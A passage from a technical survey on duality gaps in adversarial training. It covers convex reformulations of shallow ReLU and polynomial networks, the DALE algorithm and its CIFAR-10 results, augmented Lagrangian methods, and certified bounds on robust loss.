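Even when an optimal attack has finitely many atoms, keeping only the constraints at those atoms can change the optimal value of a non-convex problem, though not of a convex one. With the earlier loss 1 − (θ − δ)², keeping only the constraint at the optimal committed attack, δ = 0, lowers the primal value from 1 to 0, so the reduced problem has no gap although the full one does. The lemma would bound only the reduced problem's gap, which can be smaller than the full one because the defender's solution may fail at perturbations outside the attack's support.

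Accepting a small error everywhere works better than asking for exactness in most branches. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) develops this trade-off for separable problems, and random sampling gives a version for adversarial training. Suppose all branches have the same architecture and their outputs lie between −B and B. Any function φ in the convex hull is an average over some distribution of branches, or a limit of such averages. Draw I branches independently from that distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average differs from φ by more than s at a given input is at most 2exp(−Is²/2B²). Adding up these probabilities over all T attackable inputs shows that some draw is accurate at every one of them, with

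$$\nu\ \le\ B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2T)}{I}}\,.$$

The gap of adversarial training itself is then at most Mν for any convex loss with Lipschitz constant M. The number of constraints now enters only through its logarithm. If Δ is infinite, we can cover it with a fine grid, which adds an error that depends on how quickly the outputs change between grid points.

For the CIFAR-10 training set with whole-number colour values, ln(2T) is about 8,715. With M = B = 1, the sampling bound on the gap is 132/√I, so 1.7 million branches guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The TB/I bound would require more than 10³⁷⁸⁵ branches for the same guarantee. But for 32 branches, the most that Zhang and colleagues used in their classification experiments, the sampling bound is 23, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

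### Two-layer ReLU networks and their semi-infinite dual

For some networks a finite width removes the gap completely. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, study ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Its activation function is the ReLU, $(z)_+=\max(0,z)$, and the problem is

$$\min_{u,\alpha}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j(x_i\cdot u_j)_+-y_i\Big)^2+\frac\beta2\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|u_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2\big).$$

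The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $\alpha_j$ leaves the output unchanged, so we can choose the scaling with the lowest penalty. We can then limit each $u_j$ to length at most 1 and replace the penalty with $\beta \sum_j |\alpha_j|$.

Once the hidden neurons are fixed, choosing the output weights α is a convex problem. Its dual has one variable $v_i$ for each training example and one constraint for each neuron. Swapping the minimum over neurons with the maximum over v then gives

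$$D=\max_v\ \frac12\|y\|^2-\frac12\|y-v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n v_i(x_i\cdot u)_+\Big|\le\beta\ \text{ for all }\|u\|\le1 .$$

The dual is a semi-infinite program with n variables and one constraint for every possible neuron. A multiplier assigns each constraint a positive or negative weight, which is the corresponding neuron's output weight in an infinitely wide network. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most n + 1 neurons need a non-zero weight. A network with at least as many neurons as such a solution therefore attains the dual value, so there is no gap.

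A dataset with two points, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, shows the effect of width. A single ReLU neuron without a bias can output a nonzero value at only one of them. The example uses β = 0.1.

| Hidden neurons | Primal value | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The dual value does not depend on the width because its constraints already cover every neuron.

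Pilanci and Ergen replace the infinitely many neurons with a finite list of activation patterns, each specifying the training inputs for which a neuron is active. Among neurons with the same pattern, the outputs on the training set are linear in the weights, and the condition for having that pattern is a set of linear inequalities. The result is a finite convex program with two weight vectors per pattern, one for positive and one for negative output weights. It has the same optimal value as the original problem if the network is wide enough.

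The number of patterns is at most 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, where n is the number of data points and r is the rank of the data matrix, usually the input dimension. For 40 points in the plane, this is about 11,000. The computing time is polynomial in n for a fixed rank but grows exponentially with the rank. Pilanci and Ergen note that, unless P = NP, no method can avoid this exponential growth, even for two neurons.

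The result extends to attacks if we treat every input the attacker could choose as a training input. If there are T such inputs, a network with T + 1 neurons can match the outputs of any infinitely wide network on all of them without a larger penalty. The achievable combinations of outputs and penalty then form a convex set, so for a convex loss the attacker gains nothing by moving second. A real image dataset has so many possible attacked inputs that a network of width T + 1 is impossible to build.

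### Convex adversarial training with ReLU networks

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam et al., 2021) introduced the first convex program for adversarial training. A perturbation can switch a neuron on or off, and the original convex program for standard training would then treat the neuron as linear where it is not. Its objective could therefore be low while the real loss is high.

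One formulation allows only neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the perturbation set of each training example. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a neuron with weights v must satisfy |x·v| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ at every training input x. The network is then linear in the perturbation δ around each example, so the worst perturbation is a corner of the box, and the robust hinge loss gains a term ε‖·‖₁ inside the hinge, as it does for a linear classifier.

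The minimum of this program is an upper bound on the minimum of the true problem, because the program leaves out every network with a neuron that switches inside a box. It becomes exact when ε = 0. As ε or the number of examples grows, fewer neurons are allowed. If the zero input lies in the interior of a box, only the network with all weights equal to zero remains.

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) extends the method to the cross-entropy loss and studies how many patterns the program needs. Sampling patterns at random makes the program much smaller but restricts the network further, so the result is still an upper bound. In ordinary training on 40 random points in the plane, using more than 128 patterns hardly improved the loss. The paper's theorem guarantees that, with enough sampled patterns, one more is unlikely to lower the loss,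 but it does not bound the distance to the true optimum.

The 2021 paper compares the convex program with standard PGD training on two small datasets. One has 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 values, and uses ε = 10. The other, Mammographic Masses, has 581 training examples with five features each and uses ε = 0.12.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training objective |
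|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | PGD training | 76.56% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10 subset | Convex program | 78.36% | 66.81% | 0.651 |
| Mammographic Masses | PGD training | 81.35% | 74.00% | 0.696 |
| Mammographic Masses | Convex program | 80.00% | 75.68% | 0.966 |

On the CIFAR-10 subset, the convex program reached a lower objective than PGD training even though it searches a smaller set of networks. Bai and colleagues conclude that PGD training had failed to find the optimal network. On Mammographic Masses, the upper bound is loose. The objective of 0.966 is barely below 1, the hinge loss of a network that always outputs zero. Still, the resulting classifier is slightly more robust than the PGD-trained one. The convex program took 38 seconds of computing time on this dataset, compared with 143 for PGD training.

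Training a network to global optimality does not make it robust if the objective leaves out adversarial perturbations. The convex program for ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 subset, 81.01%, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.36%.

Bai and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that replace only the attacker's problem with a convex relaxation and leave the training problem non-convex. On the CIFAR-10 subset, the linear-programming version was 58.65% accurate under PGD attack, and the semidefinite version was 40.45% accurate.

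Solving the convex program on larger datasets can take a long time even without an attacker. For ordinary training on 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, a general-purpose convex solver took 14,879 seconds. A specialised algorithm that splits the program into simpler steps took 802 seconds and backpropagation took 74 seconds, both with a test accuracy of about 98.9%. The general-purpose solver reached a far lower training loss than either, but its network overfitted and had a test accuracy of 71%.

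Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalise the network's Lipschitz constant instead of modelling the attack. This constant limits how quickly the network's output can change with the input. They too solve a convex restriction, so its optimum is an upper bound on the optimum of the regularised problem. The method starts from a trained network and guarantees a new one whose regularised objective value is no worse. On some of their regression datasets, the new network was both more accurate and more robust.

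### An exact version for polynomial activations

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, obtain an exact reformulation by replacing the ReLU with the quadratic 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, which approximates it. Each hidden neuron's weight vector has length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. The attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

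With this activation, the output is a quadratic function of δ. Training requires the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over the ball. Finding it is a non-convex problem if the quadratic curves downwards in some direction, but minimising any quadratic over a ball has no duality gap, a fact known as the S-procedure. A number w is a lower bound on the quadratic over the ball exactly when, for some multiplier λ ≥ 0, a matrix built from w, λ and the network's weights is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). This matrix condition and the extra variable λ replace the infinitely many constraints for each example.

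The weights still enter through products. Two positive semidefinite matrices, Z and Z′, replace these products by collecting the contributions of neurons with positive and negative output weights, respectively. The output at any fixed input is linear in Z and Z′, so the problem becomes a convex semidefinite program. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that its optimal value equals that of the original adversarial training problem if the number of neurons is at least the sum of the ranks of the optimal Z and Z′. For inputs with d coordinates, 2(d + 1) neurons always suffice.

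The reformulation also shows that these networks have no duality gap between attacker and defender. With a finite training set, the epigraph form in Z, Z′ and t satisfies every hypothesis of the convex theorem, so P* = D* for any network with at least 2(d + 1) neurons. This minimum is 6,146 neurons for CIFAR-10 images and does not depend on the number of perturbations in Δ. The class of functions is also convex, so the clean-accuracy constraint adds no gap if Slater's condition holds, as Robey notes for convex classes.

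The zero gap holds for any compact Δ, but the efficient computation relies on Δ being a Euclidean ball. If Δ is an ℓ∞ box, the attacker has to minimise a quadratic over a box, which is NP-hard in general. A zero gap also does not imply that P* is low, because a network that can only represent quadratic functions may fit the data poorly.

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the semidefinite program exactly for two small datasets and tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method. The attack sizes below are the largest they tried on each dataset.

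| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer, attack size 0.9 | Adversarial | 99.3% | 76.4% |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer, attack size 0.9 | Ordinary | 99.3% | 15.0% |
| Ionosphere, attack size 0.25 | Adversarial | 80.3% | 64.8% |
| Ionosphere, attack size 0.25 | Ordinary | 83.1% | 52.1% |

The program grows quickly with the input dimension. For a full CIFAR-10 image, each of Z and Z′ has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and every training example adds a matrix condition of the same size. For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues therefore started from a trained ResNet-18, replaced its final layers with a two-layer network and trained only those. The polynomial version used 1% of the training images. They also trained a ReLU version based on the upper-bound program of Bai and colleagues. It used 500 sampled patterns and replaced the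 constraints with penalties.

| Final layers | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 94.0% | 17.0% |
| Adversarial polynomial | 1% | 93.4% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial ReLU | 1% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Adversarial ReLU | All | 92.0% | 40.05% |

These figures probably overstate the robustness. Strong multi-step attacks usually reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network at this radius to almost zero, so an attack that leaves it at 17% is weak. The exactness result also does not cover the whole network. The program protects against changes to the features that enter the final layers, but an attacker changes the pixels, and the frozen layers can turn a small pixel change into a large feature change.

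### Deeper networks

*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) proves that, for ordinary training, P = D in networks of any depth with linear or ReLU activations and sufficiently many parallel branches. Each branch plays the role that a single neuron plays in a two-layer network. According to the paper, a gap can remain in the standard deep architecture.

The gap depends on the regulariser as much as on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues proved a zero gap for deep linear networks without parallel branches, but they used the squared error and a special penalty on the singular values of the weight matrices, and the result holds only if the penalty is not too strong. *Path Regularization* (2021) studies a penalty designed to make the training of parallel ReLU networks convex.

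None of these results for deep networks accounts for an attacker. The sampling bound does apply to deep branches under attack, because it requires only that their outputs are bounded, but it needs far more branches than anyone trains. Kuelbs and colleagues list convex adversarial training of deeper architectures as future work.

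## Training through the dual: algorithms and results

None of the theorems on width gives a useful bound on the duality gap for commonly used deep networks. Robey and colleagues still trained such networks through the dual, using an algorithm called Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE). DALE enforces the limit ρ on clean loss through the multiplier μ and samples perturbations instead of searching for a single worst one.

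### How DALE works

DALE starts with μ = 0. For each example in a batch, it moves a perturbation δ through L noisy gradient steps:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\Big)\Big].$$

Here η is the step size, T is a constant called the temperature, and ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution. Π_Δ is the same projection onto Δ as in PGD. The update is a form of Langevin Monte Carlo, which samples from a density by taking noisy steps uphill on its logarithm. DALE's target density is proportional to the loss.

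The algorithm then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch plus μ times the loss on the clean batch. Finally, it updates the multiplier:

$$\mu\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta_d\,(C-\rho)\big),$$

where C is the average clean loss on the training set. With a dual step size η_d of 0.001, a clean loss of 1.0 and a limit of 0.8, the multiplier rises by 0.0002. This is gradient ascent on the dual function, because C − ρ is a slope of that function whenever the weights minimise the Lagrangian at μ.

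DALE draws new perturbations each time the weights change, so they always target the current network. It dualizes only the clean-accuracy constraint, so the relevant duality gap is $P_c^\star-D_c^\star$.

### Departures from the theory

The density proportional to the loss already smooths the attacker's optimal density too much, and the noise setting moves DALE away from that target as well. Standard Langevin sampling at temperature T produces a density proportional to the loss raised to the power 1/T, so only T = 1 gives the intended density. With a step size η of 2/255, which Robey and colleagues used for PGD, T = 1 requires a noise coefficient √(2ηT) of 0.125. They tried coefficients from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶, found that robustness declined above 10⁻⁴, and used 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10. With a step size of 2/255, that coefficient makes T about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the power about 1.6 million, which concentrates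 the density on the worst perturbations.

In practice, DALE's sampler is close to PGD. The noise is added inside the sign function, so it can only reverse the direction in which a coordinate moves. At a noise scale of 10⁻⁴, this happens 18% of the time where the gradient is 0.0001 and 0.3% of the time where it is 0.0005.

Sampling perturbations without gradient steps protects much less well against an attacker. The method in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* draws perturbations uniformly from Δ and minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of them. On CIFAR-10, the trained network correctly classified 93.77% of images under random perturbations but 0.71% under PGD.

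DALE's chains are also short, at about ten steps, and omit the Metropolis–Hastings test, which would remove sampling bias by accepting or rejecting each step. Robey and colleagues argue that the bias can still be made small if the density is log-concave, giving the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example. But a log-concave density has a single peak, while the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima in δ.

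Dual ascent requires weights that minimise the Lagrangian at the current μ, but DALE takes one gradient step at a time. Robey and colleagues rely on evidence that gradient descent finds good minima in networks with many more weights than examples. They also kept the dual step size small and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), so that μ could settle before they first cut the learning rate at epoch 150.

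Finally, the theory uses the same loss for both terms, but on CIFAR-10 DALE uses cross-entropy for the clean term and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the robust term. The KL divergence comes from TRADES, an earlier method that penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. A useless network that ignores its input has a KL divergence of zero, so only the clean-accuracy constraint rules it out. If such a network gives each of the ten classes equal probability, its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, so any limit ρ above that would allow it.

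### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255. They chose hyperparameters by robust accuracy under PGD on a validation set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and PGD-20 is a 20-step PGD attack. MART is another method that adds a penalty with a fixed weight.

| Training method | Clean | One-step attack | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
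| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 |

At ρ = 0.8, DALE beats TRADES by 4.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 points in robust accuracy. However, a second table in the paper gives a different clean accuracy for this run, 83.8%, with the same robust figures. That table also lists a run at ρ = 0.7 with 85.3% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy, so the claim that DALE exceeds 85% and 50% together holds whichever clean accuracy is correct at ρ = 0.8. The tables don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the half-point lead in robust accuracy is hard to interpret.

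Raising the limit ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.0% to 88.7% and raises its accuracy under PGD-20 from 1.5% to 31.2%. With a larger ResNet-50, robust accuracy peaks at 52.0% for ρ = 0.6 and falls to 49.9% for ρ = 1.1. With an exact solver, loosening the limit could not raise the robust loss, because every network that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. The decline must therefore come from imperfect training or from the difference between training loss and test accuracy.

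With only three sampling steps per example and ρ = 1.0, DALE reached 50.2% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, compared with 48.1% for PGD training with ten steps. The two methods use different losses, so the noise in DALE's sampling may not explain the difference. An epoch took 423 seconds with DALE, 422 with TRADES, 288 with PGD and 28 with ordinary training.

On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, the differences were smaller. DALE had 99.1% clean accuracy and 94.5% under a ten-step attack, and TRADES had 98.9% and 94.0%.

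### Fixed and adapted multipliers

Robey and colleagues plot the multiplier μ for one CIFAR-10 run. Early in training, the clean loss exceeds the limit, so μ rises and puts more weight on clean images. After several epochs the network meets the limit, μ starts to fall, and training concentrates on the robust loss.

They also trained networks with μ held fixed. None of these runs matches the robust accuracy of the best runs with adaptive μ, so they conclude that DALE's strong results depend on adapting μ.

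| Multiplier | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, μ = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed, μ = 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| Fixed, μ = 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed, μ = 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| Adapted, ρ = 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| Adapted, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Adapted, ρ = 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| Adapted, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |

There is little evidence for this conclusion. At 86.4% clean accuracy, the network trained with a fixed multiplier has robust accuracy 5.2 points higher than the one trained with an adapted multiplier. The best adapted runs are more robust than any fixed run, but they have lower clean accuracy. The smallest fixed value tested was 0.1, and robust accuracy was still rising as μ fell towards it, so smaller values might have matched the adapted runs. Once an adapted multiplier settles, training minimizes the same objective as it would with the multiplier fixed at that value. The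 practical advantage of adapting it is that the user chooses a limit on clean loss, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

The comparison with TRADES raises a similar doubt. TRADES adds six times the KL divergence to the clean loss, which is the same trade-off as μ = 1/6. DALE with μ fixed at 0.1 or 0.2 should therefore behave much like TRADES. Its robust accuracy is almost the same, but its clean accuracy is about six points higher. Some other difference in the training procedure must account for most of that gap, and it may also account for much of DALE's lead over TRADES in the main results.

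These experiments do not determine the size of the duality gap, because they measure neither $P_c^\star$ nor $D_c^\star$. The robust loss of a network that meets the limit is an upper bound on $P_c^\star$, provided the attack finds the worst perturbations. The Lagrangian of a trained network is only an upper bound on the dual function, because training may not have reached the minimum. The gap cannot be calculated from these two upper bounds.

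The results show that any gap was too small to stop a dual method from matching or beating its competitors. The multiplier's path is also weak evidence about the gap. In the example with networks A, B and C, exact dual ascent would keep switching between A and B near μ = 2. Gradient steps on the weights are too small to make such jumps, so a smooth path would not rule out a gap.

### Stronger attacks and the 2026 leaderboard

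*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, again used PGD in its tests. On CIFAR-10, DALE had 84.83% clean accuracy and 50.02% robust accuracy, compared with 80.42% and 48.54% for TRADES. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than DALE (54.89% against 51.98%), but its clean accuracy was almost eight points lower.

Neither paper tests DALE with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it. One component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size and keeps increasing the loss after PGD with a fixed step size has stalled.

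AutoAttack can change the ranking of methods. In CIFAR-10 tests from *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023), MART led TRADES by 2.8 points under PGD-20 (50.23% against 47.44%) but trailed it under AutoAttack (44.68% against 44.99%). *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) weights training examples unequally, and the accuracy of one of its ResNet-18 networks fell much further, from 55.25% under PGD to 44.22% under AutoAttack. When the paper combined its weights with the TRADES objective and KL-based perturbations, the drop was only about three points, from 53.68% to 50.60%. DALE's objective resembles that of TRADES, so its drop may be similar, but even a three-point drop would exceed its lead over TRADES and MART.

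RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks there at radius 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. A WideResNet-94-16 trained with MeanSparse led that count at 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks another network with the same architecture, by Bartoldson, first. Both are far larger than a ResNet-18, so the difference of more than 20 points from DALE is not a comparison of training algorithms. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy, 95.23%. Such combinations lie outside the original network class, like the averages that close the duality gap in the earlier examples.

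### Closing the gap with a quadratic penalty

In the example with networks A, B and C, no value of μ makes C the unique minimiser of the Lagrangian. A quadratic penalty solves this. Let s be a network's clean loss minus the limit ρ, and let κ > 0 be the weight of the penalty. The augmented Lagrangian replaces the term μs with

$$\begin{cases}\mu s+\kappa s^2 & \text{if } s\ge-\mu/(2\kappa),\\[2pt] -\mu^2/(4\kappa) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

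The second case ensures that a network with a lot of slack earns no further reward and pays no penalty for it. At μ = 2, the values are:

| Penalty weight κ | A | B | C | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When κ is above 5, the minimiser is C and the dual value equals the primal value of 0.65. An ordinary multiplier corresponds to a supporting line, which passes below the point for C. The quadratic term bends this line downwards on both sides, so it can touch the point.

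*Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024) proves under very mild conditions that the augmented dual value never exceeds the primal value. How large κ must be depends on the problem. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) surveys results for programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For these programs, under suitable assumptions, the gap tends to zero as the penalty weight grows, and a finite weight closes it if there are only finitely many candidates, as with A, B and C.

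*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) applies augmented Lagrangians, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar had studied for non-convex problems in 1974, to learning with finitely many constraints on average losses. It proves that the resulting duality gap is zero if the objective is bounded below, the set of allowed weights is closed, the losses are continuous, and the set of weights that are nearly feasible and nearly optimal is compact. This last condition fails for a ReLU network with unrestricted weights, because rescaling its layers can leave the output unchanged, but it holds if the weights are bounded.

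The optimal dual value may be reached only in the limit of an infinite penalty. To guarantee that a finite penalty suffices, Boero and colleagues also assume twice-differentiable losses, linearly independent constraint gradients and a condition on the curvature at the optimum. ReLU networks are not twice differentiable, and the robust loss usually isn't either, because the worst perturbation can jump as the weights change.

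Under all these assumptions, the error bound for a finite sample no longer contains the approximation error ν. With one constraint, a sampling error of 0.02, a multiplier of 2 and κ = 10, the bound is 0.084 for any network class. The last set of weights is also close to optimal, so randomising over earlier ones is unnecessary. However, every step still requires a near-global minimum over the weights, which is as hard to find as before.

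The experiment in *AL-CoLe* uses the same kind of recidivism task as the one by Elenter and colleagues. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the final network changed 7.6% of its predictions when the recorded gender changed. The network trained with the augmented Lagrangian changed 1.5% and was slightly more accurate, and the multipliers oscillated less during training. Randomising over the networks from the ordinary run gave similar accuracy and fairness but requires storing all of them.

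The penalty could also apply to the epigraph form, which has one constraint for each perturbation. In the earlier example with two predictors and two perturbations, P* is 1 and D* is 1/2. Adding a quadratic penalty to both constraints raises the best dual value to 1 − 1/(8κ), or 0.9875 for κ = 10. But each constraint's effective weight is then its multiplier plus a term that grows with the violation, so the weights depend on the network and are no longer fixed in advance. For each predictor, all of the effective weight falls on the perturbation that fools it, which is different for the two predictors. The penalty narrows the gap by letting the attacker respond to the network again, and an attacker who must commit before seeing the network still gets only 1/2.

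### Looking for stationary points instead

Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, do not compute a dual value at all. They consider problems of the form

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{y\in Y}\ \phi(\theta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\psi(\theta,w)\le0\ \text{ for all }w\in W,$$

and look for a stationary point, where no small change in the weights improves matters to first order. Three quantities must be small there: the gradient of the Lagrangian, the constraint violation, and the product of the multiplier and the constraint value.

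Their algorithm, iDB-PD, uses gradient ascent to estimate the worst y and the most violated constraint w. If that constraint is violated, the algorithm updates the weights in the direction closest to the objective's steepest descent that also reduces the violation at no less than a set rate. A simple formula gives this direction and the multiplier. If the constraint holds, the multiplier is zero and the update only lowers the objective.

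A stationary point can exist whether or not there is a duality gap. With the earlier loss 1 − (θ − δ)², the robust loss is 1 for every θ between −1 and 1, so each of these points is stationary, but the gap is 1. This loss also satisfies the paper's main condition on the inner problem, that φ and ψ are strongly concave in y and w. Instead of strong concavity, the paper also allows a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which every stationary point of the inner problem is a global maximum.

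The inner condition is unrealistic for image classifiers because the inner objective has local maxima in δ. Optimising over distributions of δ with the squared-norm penalty of Hounie and colleagues would make the inner problem strongly concave, but it would require finding a whole density for each image.

A further assumption is that the squared constraint violation satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds a power of the violation by the size of its gradient. This rules out weights at which the constraint fails but the gradient of the violation is zero. Melcher and colleagues note that the inequality may not hold for ReLU networks and suggest smooth activations instead. Smooth networks can still fail to satisfy it, however. If the network θ₁θ₂x from the discussion of convex programs must have squared error at most 0.5 on the point x = 1, y = 1, the inequality fails at (0, 0), where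 the error is 1 and its gradient is zero.

Let a be the exponent in the inequality, between 0 and 1. The method needs on the order of ε⁻³ iterations to bring the gradient below ε, ε^(−6a) for the violation and ε^(−3a/(1−a)) for the product. At a = 1/2 all three are ε⁻³, so a tenfold increase in accuracy takes about a thousand times as many iterations. This rate matches the best known for non-convex problems with finitely many constraints.

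The experiments train one network on two tasks, minimizing the loss on the first while limiting the loss on the second. The infinite families consist of all possible reweightings of the training examples, and a quadratic penalty on uneven weights makes the inner problems strongly concave. The networks have one hidden layer with a smooth activation. One of the five datasets, Multi-MNIST, has 20,000 images of two digits each, and another has 555 records of heart disease patients.

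On these two datasets, iDB-PD reduced all three quantities. A classical method that repeatedly adds the most violated constraints to a finite list failed to reduce the violation. Melcher and colleagues also tried adding the second task's loss to the objective with a fixed weight of 1, 2, 5 or 10. Small weights left the constraint violated, and large ones made training unstable.

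## Estimating the gap for a trained network

The DALE experiments could not measure a duality gap because training gave only upper bounds on the quantities involved. To bound the gap from above, we need an upper bound on P* and a lower bound on D* for the same loss, data and network class.

### Valid and invalid bounds

Any network's true robust loss is at least P*, but PGD can underestimate that loss, so the value it finds may be below P*.

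On the dual side, d(λ) is the lowest average loss that any weights can reach against a fixed attack λ, and it is at most D*. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead, where the loss can exceed D*. For the earlier loss 1 − (θ − δ)², D* = 0. If the attacker always plays δ = 0.2, gradient descent from θ = 0.5 ends at θ = 1 with a loss of 0.36, which is above D*. The loss at θ = −1 is −0.44, which is a lower bound on D*.

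| Quantity | What is computed | Which side it errs on |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss of a trained network | Loss under PGD | Too low for that network, so it may lie on either side of P* |
| Robust loss of a trained network | Certified upper bound | Never below P* |
| Best reply to a fixed attack λ | Loss after gradient descent | Too high for d(λ), so it may lie on either side of D* |
| Best reply to a fixed attack λ | Global minimum over the weights | Never above D* |
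| Best reply to a fixed attack λ | Minimum over all classifiers | Never above D* |
| Worst-case expected loss of a mixture of networks | Certified upper bound | Never below D* |

The complementary-slackness error that Boero and colleagues compute after training has the same difficulty, because it requires a network that globally minimises the Lagrangian. Convex reformulations give a global minimum for some wide two-layer networks, but nobody has one for a ResNet.

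The last row of the table matters for proving that a gap exists, which requires a lower bound on P* that exceeds an upper bound on D*. A certified mixture provides the upper bound, but a lower bound on P* that uses the limits of the architecture again requires a global search over the weights.

### Certifying the attacker's maximum

A certificate maximizes the loss over a larger set of activations, which contains all those the attacker can produce and makes the maximum easier to compute. This maximum is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss.

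Consider a ReLU neuron whose input a ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Its output z is the larger of 0 and a. A linear relaxation allows every z that satisfies

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. With one triangle per neuron, bounding a linear output becomes a linear program.

The equation z(z − a) = 0 and the first two inequalities together describe the ReLU exactly. A semidefinite relaxation starts from this description, replaces each product of two unknowns with a new unknown, and collects these in a matrix. For an actual input the matrix has rank one. The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite.

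Branch and bound removes the error of a relaxation by splitting the problem into cases. In one case a neuron's input is non-negative, so z = a, and in the other it is non-positive, so z = 0. The solver bounds each case separately, discards the cases whose bound is low enough and splits the rest again. The largest remaining bound is valid whenever the solver stops. Splitting on n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so exact certification of large networks is slow.

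To illustrate the differences, let the loss be z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂), z₂ = ReLU(δ₁ − δ₂), and both coordinates of δ lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2.

| Method | Certified bound | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each neuron separately | 4 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 1 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| Branch and bound, three cases | 2 | 0 |

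The first method adds the two neurons' separate maxima, although no single δ attains both. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) describes how such errors accumulate in deep networks, where many methods compute each layer's bounds from those of the previous layers. An earlier semidefinite method avoids these intermediate bounds but works only for two-layer networks.

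The paper's own certificate, RUB, writes each layer as the sum of a convex and a concave function. When Δ is an ℓ1 ball, this reduces the attacker's problem to a maximum over a finite set with two members per input coordinate, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. A second method, aRUB, replaces the network's output with its linear approximation around each input. The paper calls the result an empirical upper bound, but it is not a certificate because it can fall below the robust loss.

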